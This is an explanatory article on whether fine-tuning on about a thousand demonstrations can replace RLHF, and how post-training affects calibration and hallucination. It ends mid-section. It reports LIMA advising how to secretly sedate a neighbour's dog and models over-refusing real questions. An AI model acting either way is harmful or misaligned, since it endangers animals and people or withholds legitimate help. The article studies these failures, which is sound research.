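# Can fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations replace RLHF, and what does it do to calibration?

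## Training on demonstrations, training on preferences, and calibration

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one part of post-training, the model learns to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that people prefer.

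Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the data budgets for RLHF at roughly 100,000 to a million US dollars, more than many open research groups can afford. Researchers are therefore interested in whether a small set of demonstrations, perhaps a thousand, could replace it. They also disagree about whether imitation or reward training does more harm to calibration, which is how closely an assistant's confidence matches how often it is right.

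### What a base model does with a question

A base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since a list of quiz questions is plausible text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave the same name, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

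Both models produced the right name, but the base model lacked the tendency to treat a text as a request and to stop once it had answered it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

### Learning from demonstrations

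Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22, or 1.02. If training lifts the 0.5 to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.43. Pretraining uses the same formula. The main change, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

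Fine-tuning on demonstrations lowers the loss only by raising the probability of the demonstrations' exact tokens. A different answer that is just as good becomes less likely, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true or whether the model had grounds for it. A demonstration that names the winner of an obscure prize makes that name more likely whether or not the model learned it in pretraining, and a demonstration that reads "I don't know" makes those words more likely in the same way.

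### Learning from preferences

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned on demonstrations (SFT). For InstructGPT, the best-known early use of RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The rankings are noisy. Two labellers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

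The developers then train a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

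Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Writing $y_w$ for the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the loss on a pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Adding a constant to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself. If both answers in a pair are false, the reward model still learns to score one of them higher.

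In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

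Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, and its scores are unreliable for very different answers. The penalty also preserves some variety, whereas maximising reward alone would collapse the model onto a single high-scoring answer.

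The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a starting model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers, and a reward model scores the first one point higher. The ideal trained model then assigns the first answer a probability of 80% if $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% if $\beta = 0.1$. These probabilities are the same whether the first answer got the extra point for accuracy or for a pleasant tone.

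RLHF therefore differs from SFT in three ways. First, it trains on text the model has just generated (on-policy data), while SFT trains on text from another source, human or otherwise. Second, RLHF scores each answer as a whole, whereas SFT has a target for each token. Third, a low score in RLHF makes an answer less likely, but SFT never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, and what remains goes straight into the pairwise loss. Let $s_\theta(x, y)$ stand for $\beta$ times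 that log-ratio, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. The DPO loss on a pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs, so it is not on-policy. RLHF and DPO can together be called preference training.

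Training recipes have grown considerably since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, which its developers documented in full, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Several recipes from 2026 add a stage in which specialist models grade text that the final model writes.

With so many stages, the terms have become ambiguous. "Instruction tuning" means SFT alone in Lambert's book. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "RL instruction-tuning" and groups post-trained models under the label "instruct". Models released with "Instruct" in their names have usually had both demonstration and preference training. So when a paper reports that instruction tuning hurts calibration, the cause might be the demonstrations, the rewards or the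 two combined, and comparing the base model with the final model is not enough to determine which.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this to mean that 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 70% confidence, though those reports can't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

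The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other ten with 60% confidence and again gets six right, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

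*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes known faults in ECE. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The Brier score is often used alongside ECE. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.285. If it had said 60% on all twenty questions, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24. To score zero on both, it would have to put 100% on its twelve right answers and 0% on its eight wrong ones.

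There is reason to expect decent calibration from a model trained only to predict text, because cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining and SFT, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. That holds for fresh data, but a network that sees the same examples many times can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of what it already gets right. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for sixteen passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving. They did not measure calibration, but rising held-out loss alongside improving ratings is a reason to worry about it when a small set of demonstrations is repeated many times.

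### Three kinds of confidence

All these formulas need a confidence to start from, and a language model offers more than one.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Some researchers multiply these probabilities, some correct the product for length, and others take a plain average. Sampled confidence comes from asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Nakkiran and colleagues merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", before counting. Stated confidence is what the model writes, in words or as a percentage, when someone asks how sure it is.

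Different measures of a model's confidence in the same answer can vary widely. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 paper, describes a prompt that asks for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, as day and month, only if the model knows it. A leading open model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In a hypothetical example, the model's most common date consists of a day with probability 0.2, a dash that is nearly certain, and a month with probability 0.25. That date appears in about 5% of samples, but its average token probability is 48%, mostly because of the dash. When asked how sure it is, the model writes "90%". If its most common answer is right 5% of the time across many such questions, the model is well calibrated by sampled confidence but extremely overconfident by stated confidence.

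Real measurements show a milder version of the same split. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4. They asked OpenAI models to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer came up with how often it was correct. By that measure, one of these models, o1-preview, was roughly calibrated.

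Even the ranking of the measures depends on the questions. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed the ECE of one post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in several ways. Their sampling-based measure was semantic entropy, which scores how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

| Questions | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Sampling-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
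| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The confidence the model stated in words was a much better guide to whether it was right than its token probabilities on web searches, but a much worse one on exam questions. A claim that some kind of training "damages calibration" therefore means little unless we know which measure of confidence and which questions it refers to.

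Which kind of calibration matters depends on who needs it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the text, so they can judge a model's confidence only from what it states and from other signs of doubt in its wording. Token probabilities are useful to researchers and to software that can read them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Outsiders have to supply most of the evidence, and they can study token confidence only where a developer exposes the probabilities.

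### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Both are distinct from calibration. A model could answer every question in a certain tone and be wrong 60% of the time, while its token probabilities averaged 40%, matching its accuracy. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but its calibration could not be measured without answers.

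Research papers often blur these distinctions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The definition affects how answers are scored. SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model says it is not totally sure, while Kim and colleagues would not call that answer a hallucination.

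The choice of denominator matters at least as much. The table below gives SimpleQA results for four models. The first two sets of results come from Wei and colleagues, and the other two from OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which discusses the paper of the same name. The last two columns are calculated from the first three by division.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of all not right |
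|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 75% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 1% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

Claude 3 Haiku made a third as many errors as GPT-4o because it answered very few questions. Four in five of the answers it did give were wrong, the highest share of the four models. The last column gives the "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, defines as the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not get right. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four.

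The two newer models show that abstention can help. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, it would have lost half its correct answers along with half its errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and still got nearly as many right as o4-mini, so it must have declined mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Similarly, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the benchmark's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of them and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained more often.

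Models do not always choose well when to decline. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so declining is the only right response. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, but the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Part of what looks like a model knowing its limits is therefore a general readiness to refuse, which training can instil without teaching the model anything about which of its answers are right.

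## The case that a small set of demonstrations is enough

Researchers who think demonstrations can replace RLHF argue that a base model differs from an assistant mostly in how it responds, such as whether it stops once it has answered a question. In their view, pretraining supplies the knowledge and skills, so the model only has to learn a manner of answering, which about a thousand good examples can teach without a reward model.

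### LIMA

The main evidence is the model LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), where "alignment" means turning a base model into an assistant that does what users want. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no preference data.

The researchers wanted varied prompts, and answers that all sounded like one helpful assistant. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 400 examples, half on science and technology and half on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from a collection of standard language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of the training prompts were requests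 for something toxic or malicious, which the researchers refused in part or in full, explaining why.

From Stack Exchange, the researchers took the top answer to each question only if its score from readers' votes was at least ten. They then dropped answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. So human preferences shaped LIMA through forum readers' votes, although nobody fitted a reward model to them.

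The researchers trained the model for 15 passes over the data. Loss on held-out data rose while the answers improved, as had happened with InstructGPT, so they hand-picked a version from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 spare prompts.

In the main test, LIMA and five other models each generated one answer to each of 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and marked one as better, or neither as significantly better.

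| Rival | LIMA equal or better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

The 43% figure against GPT-4 includes ties, so LIMA won less often than that, and the judges preferred GPT-4 more often than not. LIMA did beat DaVinci003, which is the most relevant comparison for RLHF because OpenAI trained that model with it. But the two models were built on different companies' base models, so LIMA's lead could be due to a stronger base model as easily as to its training.

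The fifth model compared with LIMA, Alpaca 65B, had the same base model. The judges rated it the worse assistant, even though it was fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations and LIMA on 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to find out why so few examples worked. They fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, Stack Exchange's varied questions produced a clearly better model than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same filtered source did not visibly change the grade.

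LIMA needed few examples to improve at conversation. Its 1,000 demonstrations were all single exchanges, and in six of ten live chats it stopped following the user's instructions within three turns. The researchers added 30 example dialogues, retrained from the base model and repeated the chats. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA probably had the ability already. Six examples of answers with a prescribed structure had a similar effect. LIMA could then write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, though none of the six was a marketing plan.

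LIMA was weaker on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. One user, tired of a neighbour's barking dog, asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", and LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. Thirteen training examples had taught it to refuse some requests that looked harmful, but it did not reliably recognise harmful intent in a polite request for advice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak answer.

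The paper's main text reports no measurements of factual accuracy or calibration. The crowd workers judged which answer was better, and a fluent false answer can win that comparison. In one sample dialogue, a user asks LIMA for a fictional essay about travelling back in time to watch the Apollo 11 landing. The essay mentions Neil Armstrong's "famous first step" but then has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before him, which is probably not a change the user wanted.

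### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues offered their results as support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. LIMA is indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because it showed that few examples were needed but did not show what they changed inside the model.

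Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an assistant, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. On average, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

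The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or part of refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size. Two assistants trained with SFT alone, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct, gave similar results. In all three pairs, 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and the models differed less as an answer went on.

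These figures can overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model sees everything the assistant has written so far and might never have started the same answer itself. If 6% of tokens differ, a 200-token answer contains about twelve of them, and a single "cannot" near the beginning can determine what follows. The figures also compare how the models rank tokens, not how much probability they assign. If a base model gives "Chihuahua" a probability of 40% and the assistant gives it 95%, the position counts as unchanged when the word is the first choice of both, even though its probability has more than doubled. The ranking result therefore supports the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but it can't show that post-training leaves calibration unchanged.

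If post-training mostly changes style, a prompt might be able to supply the style instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which leaves a base model's parameters unchanged and puts the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every question. The text contains general instructions and three worked examples, one of which responds to a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. Each example answer opens by engaging with the question, uses a numbered list where one suits, and ends with a short summary.

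GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety. Mistral-7b with URIAL averaged 4.63 across the six criteria, against 4.44 for its official SFT version. Llama-2-70b with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its official RLHF version. The smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version but well above the 2.90 it scored without URIAL. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning matters less when the base model is strong.

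The URIAL results also hint that fine-tuning can do harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7b with URIAL correctly said that it had, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7b-Instruct said that it had not. One question is weak evidence, but GPT-4 also graded the prompted Mistral higher for factuality overall, 4.50 against 4.29.

The URIAL examples, however, depend on earlier preference training. Lin and colleagues modelled their style on ChatGPT and similar assistants, whose frequent use of lists they attribute to RLHF, and took the instructions from Llama-2-chat. The prompt therefore copies a style that was developed through preference training to match what people like. This saves money, but someone has to do the preference training first. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in every situation, and they say coding may still need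 tuning.

URIAL did less well on a wider range of models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares base models using URIAL with their official instruction-tuned versions on MT-Bench, which scores the first and second turns of a conversation. On the first turn URIAL was competitive, but it matched the official versions only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported success. On the second turn it was significantly worse, perhaps because its examples are all single-turn. LIMA was also weaker on later turns until the 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

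### Other sets of a thousand

The human effort that went into LIMA's examples may not have been necessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept only the 1,000 demonstrations with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama-2-7B model trained on these won 46% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's examples and lost 28%. Judges like GPT-4 tend to rate longer answers higher, but the two models' answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the gap. Human judges preferred the model trained on the 1,000 examples to one trained on all 52,000 in 71% of 425 comparisons.

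Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the long answers. They scored the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers an assistant's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. All the models below started from Llama-2-7B.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 2.7% |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat: 27,000 demonstrations, 3 million preference pairs | 5.0% |
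| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.0% |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten, with noise added in training | 7.9% |
| Tulu-2-DPO: 326,000 demonstrations, 64,000 preference pairs | 8.2% |

This is a fairer comparison than LIMA against DaVinci003 because the models share the same base. A model fine-tuned on a thousand demonstrations beat Meta's RLHF model and came close to the best DPO model, while one fine-tuned on LIMA's original set did neither. But all of these models scored far below GPT-4-Turbo, and Zhao and colleagues did not examine safety, which took some of the Meta developers' effort.

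The winning demonstrations also depended on RLHF. DaVinci003 wrote the original Alpaca answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, rewrote them. So the result shows that a thousand answers can pass on much of what preference training achieved in another model, but not that they could have achieved it without that training.

It is also unclear what makes a good example. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the Alpaca demonstrations for quality, it gave most of the 1,000 longest 3.5 out of 5, well under the 4.5 that an earlier project had required. But training on the top-rated examples produced a worse model than training on the longest ones. Advice to use "a thousand well-chosen examples" is hard to follow when the best-known ways of choosing them give such different results.

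### A thousand examples of reasoning

In 2025 two groups reported that about a thousand examples could also bring out a model's ability in competition mathematics, which, unlike manners, looks like a skill the model would have to learn.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They tested the model on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions at PhD level).

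| Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27% | 84% | 49% |
| 1,000 at random | 37% | 91% | 52% |
| 1,000 selected (s1) | 50% | 93% | 58% |
| All 59,000 | 53% | 93% | 58% |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's model) | 73% | 94% | 62% |

Training on the selected 1,000 examples worked about as well on AIME as training on all 59,000, but AIME's 30 problems are too few to rule out a sizable difference. The 95% interval for the effect of using all 59,000 runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. DeepSeek's model, also trained with SFT, used 800 times as many examples as s1 and scored much higher on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

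The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to approach a problem. They explain the gains much as LIMA does, saying that the model was exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that the examples "activate" it. Solutions that are wrong nearly half the time can teach a model to try an approach, check it and start again, but they probably didn't teach it the mathematics itself.

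Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model reasoned, by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, and showed that accuracy rose with length. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes that rise mainly to the cutoffs, which also produce it in models that weren't trained on such examples. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the thousand examples worked, but the jump from 27% to 50% on AIME doesn't depend on it.

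Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, went further with 800 examples. They searched tens of millions of problems for ones that a strong reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, and QwQ-32B) wrote the solutions, which the team ranked with a simple formula that favored length and words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on the top 800 raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 63.3%, while fine-tuning it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the score to 6.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a starting score of 27% for the same model and exam, which shows how much such scores depend on the testing method. On AIME 2025, which had only just taken place, an earlier version trained on 817 examples scored 44.6%, according to the project's code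 page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

In that earlier version, Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples. Its pretraining had included less mathematics, and of lower quality. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, compared with 57% for the newer model. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the two models differed in pretraining but were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. However, their earlier post-training also differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

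s1 and LIMO both began with a Qwen model that its developers had already tuned as an assistant, and both took their example solutions from stronger reasoning models such as R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Eight hundred examples could pass on R1's way of working, but no one had those examples until R1 existed. R1's training also mostly rewarded correct answers rather than answers people liked, so s1 and LIMO are evidence about RLHF only by analogy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), which compares models token by token as Lin and colleagues did, accepts that much of what tuning changes in ordinary assistants is style, but finds that this may be less true of reasoning.

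### Measuring what post-training adds, in bits

The original wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis is weak because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning. Supporters cited different evidence for it (small datasets, small changes in parameters, short prompts), and critics could answer that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaced the imprecise terms with a quantity, the length of a computer program.

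A task $T$, in their definition, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs, for example school mathematics problems and a check of the final answer. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights, and let $P_\theta$ be a program $P$ that can use them freely. The complexity of reaching score $\delta$ on the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that does it:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

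The restated hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. For example, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long without a model, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, but it might be only a few lines if it could call a good model.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built working programs and counted their bits. Each program's length is an upper bound on the true complexity. The count includes the Python script and any data or weights it carries, but not the model or the standard software libraries.

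They built three kinds of programs. Some put a prompt in front of each question, as URIAL does. Others contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights, stored at 16 bits per weight or fewer. The rest contain demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them at run time.

To save space, the model itself compresses the demonstrations. A token to which it gives probability $p$ takes up $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so predictable text takes up almost no space. The three-token answer from the earlier SFT loss example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, would take 1 + 0.15 + 0.32, or about 1.5 bits, which is its SFT loss in base 2. The program unpacks one batch of demonstrations, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to unpack the next. A demonstration therefore adds less to the length when the model, trained on the earlier batches, gives it a higher probability.

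The programs were short compared with the models' pretraining data, which ran to tens of terabytes. After pretraining alone, Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved under 30% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which was the script, raised that to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", the best scores required a little over a megabyte.

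Under this definition, the fact that more data would raise the score further is not an objection, because complexity is always measured for a particular score. That makes the hypothesis clearer but also harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not specify how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They provide a curve of program length against score and leave readers to judge.

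They count the size of the final program and not the work of finding it. This matters for replacing RLHF because a short program can still be hard to find. In their own IFEval experiment, the benchmark came with no demonstrations, so they generated some with Olmo3 32B Thinking, a model already trained with reinforcement learning on exactly this sort of instruction. They had it write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept those that passed the checks. A megabyte was enough to transfer the skill, once reinforcement learning had produced a model that could demonstrate it.

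The scores also don't measure most of what RLHF is for. GSM8K and IFEval have automatic checks, and the third task, English-to-French translation, is scored against reference translations. The definition would also allow someone to score honesty, or the Brier score of a model's stated confidence, and ask how many bits that would take, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not try this.

Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6 gigabytes, the size of the whole model. After post-training, enlarging the program beyond about one kilobyte made almost no difference, and scores were higher, with SmolLM3 rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. A short prompt could now elicit performance that had previously required far more information.

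Defenders of small demonstration sets can take this as confirmation that the ability was mostly there before post-training. But the post-training that made it so accessible used about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo models. It included training data for both of these tasks, which may explain part of the effect, and it combined SFT with reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested only the finished model, so we can't tell from their measurements whether the demonstrations alone would have been enough.

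## The case that a model must be judged on its own answers

The most successful small sets of demonstrations, such as the rewritten Alpaca answers and the LIMO solutions, came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Advocates of feedback don't think this is a coincidence. They argue that a model has to generate its own answers and get feedback on which ones are good, because answers written by someone else can't correct mistakes that only this model makes.

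### InstructGPT against its own demonstrations

Much of the early support for this view came from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3 at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters: the unmodified model, the model with worked examples in the prompt, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations (SFT), and the SFT model after RLHF. Contractors judged the answers to prompts from OpenAI customers who had not contributed to the training data.

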